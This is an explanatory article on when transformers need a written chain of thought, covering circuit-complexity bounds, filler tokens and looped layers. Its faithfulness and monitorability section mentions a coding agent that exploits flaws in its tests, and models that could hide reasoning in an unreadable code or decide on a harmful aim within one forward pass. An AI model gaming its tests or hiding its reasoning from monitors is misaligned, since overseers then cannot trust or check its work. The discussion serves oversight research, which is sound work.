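# When Transformers Need Visible Chain-of-Thought Tokens and When They Can Compute Without Them

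## How a transformer computes, and what an intermediate token adds

Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all the leading models are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. A transformer performs a fixed number of processing steps for each token, but it can get more steps by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought (CoT), and reading it back as input. CoT makes models more capable and leaves a written record that people or other programs can check for signs of misbehaviour. How useful that record is depends partly on how much a model can work out without writing it down.

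Suppose a model has to start with 7, multiply by 3, subtract 5, multiply by 4, add 9 and double the result. Each step needs the result of the one before. An experimenter can test the model on this problem in three ways. With no CoT, the model must give 146 immediately after the question. With filler tokens, a row of dots separates the question from the answer. The model processes the dots like any other tokens, but they contain no information about the task. With CoT, the model writes 21, 16, 64 and 73 before it gives 146.

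There are three separate questions about a task: whether it needs intermediate tokens, whether those tokens must carry information, and whether that information must be readable. A model that fails when it answers at once but succeeds with written working may have needed the numbers it wrote, or only the extra tokens. Replacing the numbers with dots helps to tell these apart, because if the model does as well with dots, the tokens did not have to carry information. Success with the numbers also doesn't show that people must be able to read them, since a model that wrote the same results in a private code could gain just as much.

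### Inside a forward pass

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the transformer in the form that theorists use. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

The first part, attention, moves information between positions. The layer computes a query vector for position *i*, and a key vector and a value vector for every position *j* that *i* may draw on. The score of *j* is the dot product of the query with the key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and position *i* receives the weighted sum of the values. The second part is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Each part adds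 its output to the vector already at that position.

A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer. The model computes the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To generate more text, the model appends the new token to its input and runs another forward pass.

In models that generate text, a mask stops each position from attending to later ones. The hidden state at position *i* after layer ℓ therefore depends only on the hidden states at positions 1 to *i* after layer ℓ − 1. This rule largely explains why some tasks need written steps.

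In practice, the model stores the keys and values of earlier positions at each layer in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. This saves time but adds no new path for information to move between positions. The cache gives the model a private memory for continuing a calculation from token to token only in a limited sense. Earlier hidden states stay available, but a new position at layer 40 can use only the cached keys and values of layer 40, which come from hidden states one layer lower.

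### Up, to the right, and back down

Information in a transformer can move from a lower layer to a higher one, at the same position or a later one. Suppose a model has 100 layers, roughly the number the blog Astral Codex Ten gives for frontier models, and has worked out the partial result 64 by layer 60. Later positions can use that result from layer 61 onward, which leaves them 40 layers to work with. To use it at an earlier layer, such as layer 5, the model has to write 64 as a token, which enters the next forward pass at the bottom and passes through all 100 layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory because no other path leads from a later layer to an earlier one.

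In this way, five written tokens can link up to 500 layers of dependent processing. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, while a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so the token leaves out most of what the model has computed at the top layer and passes on the rest as text.

A dot supplied by the experimenter does not carry a partial result from the top layer back to the bottom, so even with a thousand dots the longest path is still 100 layers. But each dot adds a position with its own column of hidden states, and the model can compute these columns side by side. This can help even with the sequential-looking sum above, because it expands into 7×3×4×2 − 5×4×2 + 9×2, and the three products do not depend on one another. One position could compute 168 while its neighbours computed 40 and 18, and a later position could combine them a few layers up. Extra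 positions therefore add parallel computation (steps that can happen at the same time), while the number of layers still limits serial computation (steps that must happen in order).

A designer can also deepen the forward pass itself by using a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a four-layer model runs its two middle layers three times, for a depth of eight. OpenAI's Astra model uses such loops, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping raises the limit on the serial work a model can do between tokens but doesn't remove it. Opaque serial depth measures this limit as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step.

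### Circuits and their classes

Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, defines these two resources exactly. A circuit passes input bits through a loop-free network of gates to produce an output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. If gates that don't depend on one another work at the same time, depth measures time and size measures hardware. The usual gates are AND, OR and NOT. Some circuits also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Since each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, theorists study families with one circuit for each input length *n*, and ask how size and depth grow with *n*.

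Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that circuits describe transformers better than the older classification by grammars and automata, because a stack of layers is a parallel computation of fixed depth. Attention is the counterpart of the majority gate, since it averages over many positions, which a shallow circuit cannot do with AND, OR and NOT gates alone. Theorems place transformers among the following classes.

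| Class | Resources | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Deciding whether most bits in a string are 1 |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log *n*, polynomial size; gates with at most two inputs | Finding a ball under one of five cups after a long list of shuffles |
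| L | A step-by-step machine with working memory proportional to log *n*, enough for a few counters | Deciding whether a path joins two points in a network of two-way links |
| P | A step-by-step machine whose running time is polynomial in *n* | Working out the output of a given circuit on given inputs |

A circuit of logarithmic depth can track the cups. Two successive shuffles amount to one combined shuffle, so the circuit can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merge the results, and combine 1,000 shuffles in ten rounds. Nobody knows how to do this in a number of rounds that stays constant as the list grows. The unrolled sum, by contrast, stays in TC0 however many steps it has, because TC0 circuits can multiply and add long lists of whole numbers. A task that looks serial can therefore have a shallow solution.

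Fast parallel algorithms can take a long time to find. In bipartite matching, the goal is to pair off two groups so that everyone gets an acceptable partner. Ordinary step-by-step algorithms for it are old and fast. In June 2026, five researchers showed that many processors working together can solve it in time polynomial in log *n*, which had been an open question since the 1980s (Aaronson, 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). This still requires more depth than a fixed stack of layers offers as *n* grows, but the result shows that a parallel method may exist even when none is known.

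Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Only the first inclusion has been proved strict, because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority and TC0 circuits can. Theorists widely believe that the remaining inclusions, TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P, are also strict, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that even whether TC0 equals P remained open. The theorems show that, under assumptions about numerical precision and type of attention, a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC0, while one with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems in P. The general argument that some tasks need a chain of thought therefore rests mostly on the unproven belief that TC0 is smaller than P.

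The belief should be dated, because AI systems are now settling old questions in this field within weeks of each other. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) highlights one that proves randomness adds nothing to what a machine with logarithmic memory can do. This proof shows that some classes around L are equal, but it doesn't separate any. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, also lists no separation of TC0, NC1, L or P. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture.

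An OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, published the next day, may also prove, as an intermediate step, that general circuits need at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates, for some positive constant *a*, to check a list for duplicates. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, this would be the first faster-than-linear lower bound for a problem of this sort, but independent specialists have yet to confirm it. A proof separating TC0 from P would have to rule out circuits of every polynomial size, though only those of constant depth.

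OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how slow any algorithm for logical satisfiability must be. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after that refutation, then raising it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. These changes give little reason to expect TC0 to equal P, but the fact that a conjecture is widely believed is now weaker support for it than it seemed a year ago.

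### What a network can express, learn and do by habit

The classes describe what a transformer can express, meaning whether any setting of its weights solves a problem at every input length. If no such setting exists, no training method can find one, but even if one exists, training may never reach it. For example, suitable weights may compute the unrolled sum without written steps, but training mostly on examples of people working from left to right does little to steer a model towards those weights. Astral Codex Ten makes the related point that unlimited looping would let a model finish a whole problem without text if developers could train a model to use it, which they currently cannot. Models learn much of their skill at written reasoning from human text, which contains no examples of reasoning in vectors.

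The classes also describe how the computation a problem requires grows with input length, so they don't determine whether a given model can do a five-step sum. A model with 100 layers may well get it right without intermediate tokens, and no theorem about TC0 gives the length at which the model would start to fail. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between formal results and the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. For now, researchers have to establish that link by measuring what trained models can do.

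A model that could answer 146 immediately may still write out the steps out of habit, because its training favoured doing so. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the text, because a model that needs the written steps cannot do the task without them, whereas a propensity to write them can change with further training or when the model has some reason not to write its reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much necessity and propensity each contributed in the cases where monitors have caught models misbehaving.

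### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought may mislead a reader even when the model needs it to reach the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can identify relevant properties of a model's behaviour, here from its chain of thought. The two often go together, but a text can have one without the other. A model might compute 146 from the three products and then write out the left-to-right working, which would be unfaithful to its method but would still correctly show a reader that it was only doing a sum. Similarly, a programming agent that writes "let's hack" and then exploits a flaw in its tests may leave out most of how it found the flaw, but the overseer can still tell that it set out to cheat. Conversely, if a model accurately records every step in a code that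 nobody can decipher, the text is faithful but useless to a monitor.

Researchers have used tests of faithfulness as a proxy for monitorability. A common method is to alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes; if it seldom does, the model probably relied little on the text. Korbak and colleagues object that such evaluations do not distinguish a model's need to reason in text from its tendency to do so, and that they typically use simple question answering. A model that ignores its written reasoning on an easy sum may depend on it entirely in a long planning task.

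Their own case for monitoring rests on the claims that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The direction of information flow supports only the first claim. The chain of thought is readable because the model was trained on human language, and further training of another kind could erode that readability. The architecture also doesn't determine which part of the reasoning the model writes down. A model might write down the long, harmless part of a calculation and settle on a harmful aim within a single forward pass, and some harmful acts may not need a long calculation at all.

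## What theory proves about transformers with and without written steps

Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, with a ball under B. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 4. The row changes from ABCDE to BACDE, BDCAE, BDEAC and finally ADEBC, so the ball ends up in position 4. A person would keep track by updating the row after each swap. A transformer that must answer immediately has to process the whole list of swaps in one forward pass, with the same number of layers however long the list is.

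Theorists have proved limits on what such a pass can compute. They have also designed theoretical transformers that overcome those limits by writing out the row after every swap.

### From layers to circuits

The main limit is that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC0. This holds when the number of layers, *L*, is the same for all input lengths *n* and every number inside the transformer has on the order of log *n* bits. That is about enough bits to write down a position in the input or a share of 1/*n*, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the proof, which builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and then joins the circuits.

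Suppose for simplicity that the vectors have a fixed length too. A query and a key then contain on the order of log *n* bits between them, so a table of all possible pairs has only polynomially many entries, and a constant-depth circuit can look up the score in it. A lookup table also works for the feed-forward network, which handles one position at a time. The sums in attention are harder because they run over all *n* positions. The circuit needs majority gates to add up *n* exponentials for the softmax and then *n* weighted values. Each position gets its own copy of the circuit and the copies run in parallel, so one layer takes constant depth and polynomially many gates. Stacking *L* layers multiplies both by a constant, so the result is a TC0 circuit.

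The class depends on the precision and the type of attention. Besides softmax, theorists study two idealised forms called hard attention, in which a head either puts all its weight on a single top-scoring position or divides it equally among all positions tied for the top score.

| Attention | Bits per number | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, or an equal average over the top-scoring positions | Proportional to log *n* | TC0 |
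| Softmax, or an equal average over the top-scoring positions | Fixed | AC0 |
| A single top-scoring position | Any number | AC0 |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved an AC0 bound for fixed precision. Fixed precision is so limiting because a weight of 1/*n* rounds to zero once *n* is large enough, so a head can no longer average over the whole input. For softmax attention, both this bound and the TC0 bound for logarithmic precision are essentially tight. If the vectors may grow polynomially with *n*, transformers can solve everything in AC0 with fixed precision and everything in TC0 with logarithmic precision.

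Real models use fixed-size number formats, which would confine them to AC0 if inputs could grow without limit. For inputs that fit in a context window, the assumption of logarithmic precision usually describes real models better, since a 32-bit format can represent attention weights as small as one millionth.

### Cups, graphs and an unproved separation

No transformer with fixed precision can track the cups on lists of every length, and the proof doesn't depend on any conjecture. Any string of bits can be turned into a list of swaps by replacing each 1 with "swap 1 and 2" and each 0 with "swap 4 and 5". Cup A then ends in position 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even. A transformer that tracked the cups could therefore decide whether a string has an even number of 1s. This problem is called parity, and AC0 circuits provably cannot compute it.

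TC0 circuits can compute parity, so the argument for transformers with logarithmic precision needs a harder problem. Tracking five cups is complete for NC1, so a very simple circuit can rewrite any problem in NC1 as a list of shuffles of five cups. If a TC0 circuit could track the cups, TC0 would equal NC1. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this works, because tracking four or fewer takes only a few stages of counting with remainders, which TC0 circuits can do.

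Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points in a network, is at least as hard as tracking the cups. We can represent the swaps as a graph with a row of five dots before the first swap and another row after each swap, linking each dot to the place where its cup goes next. The ball ends in position 4 exactly when a path leads from its starting dot to the fourth dot of the last row, so any method for connectivity can also track cups. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) notes that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve either problem on inputs of every length if the standard conjectures hold. For connectivity, the weaker conjecture that TC0 is smaller than L is enough.

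These separations remained unproved in early December 2026. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) goes through the lower bounds that AI systems proved in late November. They concern arithmetic circuits, matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, and none compares TC0 with a larger class. The possible new bound for finding duplicates in a list cannot separate TC0 from NC1 either, because a constant-depth circuit can find duplicates by comparing all pairs at once. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether TC0 equals NC1, since both classes lie inside P.

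Researchers are nevertheless revising their expectations. Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University is more cautious. In Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), he puts the chance of an eventual answer at perhaps 5%, up from 1% before the duplicates result. TC0 versus NC1 may well be easier to settle. Theorists have known since the 1990s that constant-depth threshold circuits need slightly more than a linear number of wires to compute parity. A bound of the same form with a better constant, for a problem like the cups, would prove that TC0 and NC1 differ.

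### A limit without a conjecture

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit on multi-layer decoders, the type of transformer that generates text, without assuming anything about circuit classes. The task they study is to apply *L* functions in sequence. The prompt contains the functions written out as tables, a starting value and a list of extra inputs *w*. The first function turns the starting value into *i*₁, the second turns *i*₁ and *w*₁ into *i*₂, and so on up to *i*_*L*.

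This is hard because the prompt puts the table for the last function first and the extra inputs at the end. The causal mask prevents the positions that hold this table from attending to anything after them, so they have no information about which entry the answer will depend on.

The proof models the transformer as a communication game with one player for each block of the prompt and one round for each layer. In each round, a player may question the players whose blocks come earlier. An earlier player replies but then forgets the question, just as an earlier position in a decoder keeps no trace of later queries. The width of the transformer limits the length of the messages. Chen and colleagues show that after *L* rounds, many versions of the last table have produced the same messages. Some of those versions require different answers, so the last player must sometimes be wrong.

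The theorem applies when *H* · *d* · *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)), where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* the dimension of each head, *p* the number of bits per number, *n* the length of the prompt and *L* the number of layers. *L* can therefore grow only about as fast as log log *n*. With one extra layer, a much smaller transformer can solve the task. A single layer is also enough if the model can write down the *L* intermediate values. This result is the first unconditional proof that a chain of thought can help.

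The condition is far from practical settings. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem covers a tiny model with *H* · *d* · *p* = 1,000 only when the prompt is longer than 10^768 tokens. The task is also easy in that, for any fixed *L*, it lies in TC0 and takes only *L* table lookups. Chen and colleagues therefore show that a transformer can have one layer too few for a particular task. The TC0 bound gives tasks that no transformer of fixed depth can solve, but only if the conjectures are true.

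The mask is also why the proof could avoid the open problems about circuits. In an encoder, where every position can attend to every other, about log *L* layers are enough for the same task. A comparable lower bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

### Writing the row after each swap

Written steps make the cup problem easy. After reading the list of swaps, the model writes the rows ABCDE, BACDE, BDCAE, BDEAC and ADEBC, each as one token. To write the next row, it needs only the latest row and the next swap. There are 120 possible rows and 10 possible swaps, so a feed-forward network can do the update with a table of 1,200 entries, however long the list is.

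Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that this works for every regular language, meaning every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one pass from left to right. Tracking the cups is one such problem, with 120 states. For an input of length *n*, the transformer needs *n* + 1 written steps.

The difficult part is finding the right swap. Suppose BDCAE is the latest token, so the model needs the third swap. One head spreads its attention equally over a marker at the start of the input and the two rows written before BDCAE. The marker has the value 1 and the rows have the value 0, so the head outputs 1/3. Each input position computes its own number in a similar way, and the model then has to match the 3 for BDCAE with the 3 for the third swap.

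Merrill and Sabharwal do this with layer normalisation, which transformers already apply to keep their vectors at a standard size. They represent a number *x* by the vector (*x*, 1, −*x*, −1), scaled to length 1. The score between a query for *q* and a key for *k* is then (*qk* + 1) / √((*q*² + 1)(*k*² + 1)), which equals 1 only if *q* = *k*. For *q* = 3, the third swap scores 1, the second about 0.990 and the fourth about 0.997, so hard attention picks the third.

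Softmax attention could not easily do this with weights of ordinary size. At the thousandth swap, the correct score exceeds the neighbouring one by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so the head would spread its attention over many swaps unless the model multiplied the scores by an enormous factor. The construction proves that suitable weights exist in an idealised transformer, but it gives little reason to think that training would find this method.

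The written rows must carry information because each update depends on the row before it, but the proof would still work if each of the 120 possible rows were replaced by its own arbitrary symbol. The tokens also don't have to describe the whole situation. A model that has to report only the ball's position can write 2, 1, 1, 1, 4 and leave out the other cups.

### A ladder of written steps

How much a transformer gains from written steps depends on how the number of steps grows with input length. The following results assume logarithmic precision.

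| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | All regular languages, including the five cups |
| Proportional to *n*² | Also whether a path joins two points in a network of one-way links |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds nothing to the class, even though each step sends a result back to the first layer, because a short chain has few possible versions. If the model writes log₂ *n* tokens from a vocabulary of 120, there are 120^(log₂ *n*) possible chains, or about *n*^6.9. This number is polynomial, so a circuit can check every token of every chain in parallel, testing whether it is the one the transformer would have written after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's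 answer. Because the checks all run in parallel, the whole circuit has constant depth.

In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with a logarithmic number of written steps can solve only problems in L. Li and colleagues tightened this bound to TC0, as Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper explains. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, a model that tracks the cups on lists of every length must write more than a logarithmic number of rows. A model that instead loops its layers a logarithmic number of times can track the cups without writing any rows.

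When the chain grows in proportion to *n*, the number of possible chains is exponential, so a polynomial-size circuit can't check them all. But linear chains are still limited. Merrill and Sabharwal show that an ordinary machine can simulate a transformer with *t* written steps in memory proportional to *t* + log *n*, and in time proportional to *t*² + *n*², ignoring logarithmic factors. The time bound has squares because each new token's query must be compared with all the earlier keys. The time bound also implies that a transformer with polynomially many steps can't solve any problem outside P.

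Li and colleagues reach a similar result using circuits, for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits. With *T* written steps, and vectors whose length grows like log *n*, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. It can write the value of one gate at each step, looking up the earlier values that the gate depends on. A deep circuit therefore needs no more written steps than a shallow one with the same number of gates. In their experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations, repeated squaring and computing a circuit's output, especially for models with few layers.

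### Simulating a Turing machine

To show that transformers can solve every problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal have a transformer simulate a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer with a head that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. The tape may grow with the input, so it doesn't fit into one token. Each token instead records only what changed at that step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The transformer works out the contents of the tape from these records.

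Suppose a machine keeps the cups on its tape, one per cell, and has to swap the cups in cells 1 and 2. It starts at cell 1, stores A in its state, writes A back and moves right. At cell 2 it stores B, writes A and moves left. At cell 1 it writes B and moves right again. The model has now written three tokens, one for each step, and to produce the fourth it has to determine which symbol is under the head.

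The transformer first adds up the head's moves. Right, left and right make one step to the right, so the head is at cell 2. It then finds the last earlier step when the head was at cell 2, which is the second step, and reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step, which is A. This is correct because the row is now BACDE.

Attention can carry out all three operations. An attention head that attends equally to all earlier positions outputs the average move, which is the tape head's position divided by the number of tokens. Normalisation removes the divisor, as it did for the swaps. A second attention head finds the latest matching position. If the tape head has never visited the cell, the model reads the original input or a blank. The feed-forward network then looks up the machine's next action in a finite table. Each step of the machine takes one token, so simulating a polynomial-time machine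 takes polynomially many tokens, plus a few more to copy out the answer.

Merrill and Sabharwal assume averaging hard attention in this proof. They also alter the transformer slightly, so that a position cannot attend to itself and the normalisation can act on selected parts of a vector. These assumptions may not be essential. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine if the number of written steps is unlimited. The amount of computation required is a more practical obstacle, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that a polynomial number of forward passes through a large model is likely to be intractable.

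### How short a chain can be

One row per swap is enough, but a shorter chain might also work. Amiri, Huang and colleagues prove in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) that for some problems the chain cannot be much shorter, at least if each head attends to a single position.

A head looks at only one position at a time, but the whole input can influence which position it selects. For example, a single head can check whether *N* bits are all 1 by attending to a 0 if there is one. So the fact that parity depends on every bit does not by itself prove that a model needs many tokens to compute it.

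Amiri and colleagues instead fix some of the input symbols, chosen to draw the attention heads away from the rest. Each hidden state then depends on at most *c* of the remaining symbols, where *c* doesn't grow with the input, so a chain of *t* tokens depends on at most a constant times *t* symbols. If *t* grows more slowly than *N*, they can fix those symbols too, which determines the answer while most of the input is still free. But parity isn't determined until every bit is fixed, so the chain must grow at least in proportion to *N*. The same holds for the cups, since swaps can encode parity. More generally, to recognize a regular language, this type of transformer needs either no written steps or a number proportional to the length of the input.

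They prove similar bounds for other problems. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Problem | Minimum length of the chain | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of *N* bits | *N* | The running parity after each bit |
| Product of two *N*-digit binary numbers | *N*, for the middle digit alone | A Fourier transform, with *N* log *N* tokens |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | The lower half of the numbers, in order |
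| Path between two points in a network with *V* points and *E* one-way links | *E* log *V* | A search that spreads out from the first point |

The gap for multiplication may narrow. Aaronson reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that a Fourier transform needs only about *N*√(log *N*) linear gates. Using this result to shorten the chain of thought would take further work, because linear gates and written tokens are different resources.

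These lower bounds are consistent with the TC0 results because they assume attention to a single position, which is weaker than softmax attention and keeps the transformer within AC0. Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, so a transformer with logarithmic precision and softmax attention might need no chain for them. The bounds apply to real models only to the extent that those models behave like the weaker kind.

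Amiri and colleagues give a reason to think that transformers often need long chains of written steps. A function's sensitivity on a given input is the number of single-bit changes that would alter its output. For parity, every such change alters the output, so the sensitivity always equals the input length *N*. Hahn and Rofin showed earlier that a transformer can compute a function this sensitive on long inputs only with finely tuned weights, which training is unlikely to find. In experiments with parity on up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues could leave out about two of every three written steps before training failed. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to the input length. It is still unknown whether a more realistic type of transformer could learn a much shorter chain.

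### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can also use extra computation to generate many short chains and take a majority vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares this with generating one long chain. The task is to decide which of two points is connected to a starting point, given that exactly one is.

Assuming that L is not contained in TC0, they prove that a single chain of polynomial length solves the problem, while a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than chance. In the cups example, each short chain follows the ball through only a few swaps and then guesses. Voting doesn't make up for this, because a TC0 circuit can compute each short chain and one more majority gate can count the votes, so the whole procedure stays within TC0.

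This first theorem covers only chains of constant length. To study longer ones, Mirtaheri and colleagues replace the transformer with a simpler model, in which each written step is a query that reveals the neighbours of one point. If the network consists of two separate paths of length *L* with shuffled labels, *L* − 1 queries are enough to find the answer, but with (*L* − 2)/2 or fewer the success rate is exactly one half.

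The exponential gap between one long chain and many short ones comes from a network with about *d* junctions. Two paths lead from each junction to the next, one of length *l* and one of length 2*l*, and a chain cannot tell in advance which is shorter. A chain with slightly more than 2*ld* queries almost always succeeds, because it has enough queries to take the long path every time. A chain with a budget clearly below 1.5*ld* must happen to pick the short path at unusually many junctions, and its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with *d*. A majority vote over such chains therefore needs exponentially many of them. The shortest route has length *ld*, so this holds even for some budgets that would be sufficient if that route were known in advance.

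The exponential result is a theorem about the simpler model, which can query only points it has already found. A transformer has the whole list of links in its input and may follow several in one forward pass. Experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues still support the general pattern. They tested a small transformer trained on these networks and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Over part of the range, a small cut in chain length required a large increase in the number of chains to compensate.

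### From growing inputs to a finite model

The TC0 bound concerns growing inputs, so it doesn't rule out a deep model that tracks the cups on every list it is likely to receive. Merrill and Sabharwal show that 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognise any regular language on inputs of length *n*, by combining neighbouring steps in pairs. By this formula, 32 layers can handle about 64 swaps in a single forward pass, and 100 layers can handle more than eight million. The bound alone therefore gives no reason to expect a model of that depth to write out the rows.

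The bounds also concern the worst case. A transformer that fails on some lists may still be right on nearly all of them, and Amiri and colleagues list the lack of average-case results as a limitation. This matters less for the cups, because a hard list can easily be disguised as a random one. To do this, one adds a random shuffle to the end of each step and undoes it at the start of the next. Each step then looks completely random, but the final row is the same apart from the last shuffle, which is known. If a transformer without written steps were right on 90% of lists of random shuffles, one could disguise a hard list many times, take the most common answer and be right almost every time. A constant-depth circuit could do this in parallel. So if TC0 circuits cannot track the cups in the worst case, even when the circuit for each input length may be chosen freely, they cannot do so reliably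 on long random lists either. No similar argument is available for most everyday tasks.

Training may also fail to teach a transformer a function that it can express. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions do not show that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Parity is well inside TC0, but transformers trained without written steps fail at it on long inputs.

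## What theory proves about filler tokens and extra layers

Suppose a thousand dots follow the list of swaps in the cup problem, and the model must answer at the last dot. The dots give it a thousand extra columns of hidden states to compute in, but they don't let it write down a row of cups and read that row back at the first layer, as a chain of thought would. Theorists call such tokens padding or pause tokens, and have worked out fairly precisely what the extra columns let a transformer compute.

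### Counting paths

In a transformer with *L* layers, the vector that enters the first layer at any position depends only on the token there and its position in the text. A dot's token and position are fixed in advance, so its vector contains nothing about the question. Each hidden state depends only on hidden states one layer lower, so every path from the question to the answer moves up one layer at each step. Since the answer comes from layer *L*, every path crosses *L* layers, however many dots there are.

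Dots add paths without making them longer. At each layer, information can move any distance to the right, so a four-layer model has 286 paths from the last word of the question to the tenth dot and 1,771 to the twentieth. All of them are four layers long. In a model with *L* layers, writing out *t* steps lengthens the longest path to (*t* + 1)*L* layers.

This argument assumes that the experimenter fixes the number of dots. A model that decides when to stop can encode a small message in the number of dots, about ten bits if it can write up to a thousand. The dots must also come after the question, because the causal mask prevents earlier positions from attending to it. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler raised the accuracy of open-weight models only when it came between the question and the answer.

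### One dot for each gate

A small circuit shows how a model can use the extra positions. The circuit computes whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s. Three gates read all the bits: the first outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1, the second if fewer than two are, and the third if all three are. A fourth gate outputs 1 if at least two of the first three gates output 1. On the input 101, the first three gates output 1, 0 and 0, so the fourth outputs 0. On 111, they output 1, 0 and 1, so the fourth outputs 1.

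The circuit has four gates but the input has only three tokens, so we add four dots. In the first layer, each of the first three dots attends equally to the three bits and receives their average, which is 2/3 for the input 101. The feed-forward network then compares this average with a threshold that depends on the dot's position. In the second layer, the fourth dot averages the first three dots' results and compares that average with 2/3. All four dots are the same symbol, so only their positions determine which gate each one computes.

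*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) extends this idea to any circuit of constant depth. Different gates may read different inputs, so the construction uses one dot for each wire and one for each gate, and the positional encodings contain the wiring diagram. One transformer layer copies a value onto each wire, and the next adds up the wire values at each gate. The parity circuit has 12 wires and four gates, so it would take 16 dots and four transformer layers.

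Three bits don't need any dots, because the last input position could compare the average with all three thresholds by itself. Dots matter when the input positions can't hold all the gates. For example, a circuit with *n*³ gates has a million gates for a 100-bit input. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) had already shown that a transformer can carry out any TC0 circuit if the prompt includes a description of the circuit. London and Kanade's construction puts the description in the positional encodings, so the added tokens can be blank.

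### What padding adds

The exact results depend on numerical precision, as they do for transformers without filler.

| Bits per number | Without filler | With polynomially many filler tokens | Is the gain proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Part of AC0 | Exactly AC0 | Yes, if each input length may have its own unrelated model |
| Proportional to log *n* | Within TC0 | Exactly TC0 | No |

The proof for fixed precision does not depend on any conjecture. A circuit whose size grows like *n*^*k*, for some fixed *k*, can simulate a transformer without filler. But for every *k*, AC0 contains functions that need more than *n*^*k* gates, so a transformer without filler cannot compute all of AC0. If one simple procedure has to generate the models for all input lengths, London and Kanade prove a gain only for models of a given depth, and only with 2^((log *n*)^*c*) filler tokens for some constant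 *c*. If *c* is 2, a thousand input tokens would require about 10^30 filler tokens.

For logarithmic precision, the same argument would require a problem in TC0 that provably needs large circuits, and no such problem is known. A circuit that simulates attention has at least about *n*² wires because every position can attend to every other, but the best lower bounds for TC0 circuits are only slightly above *n*.

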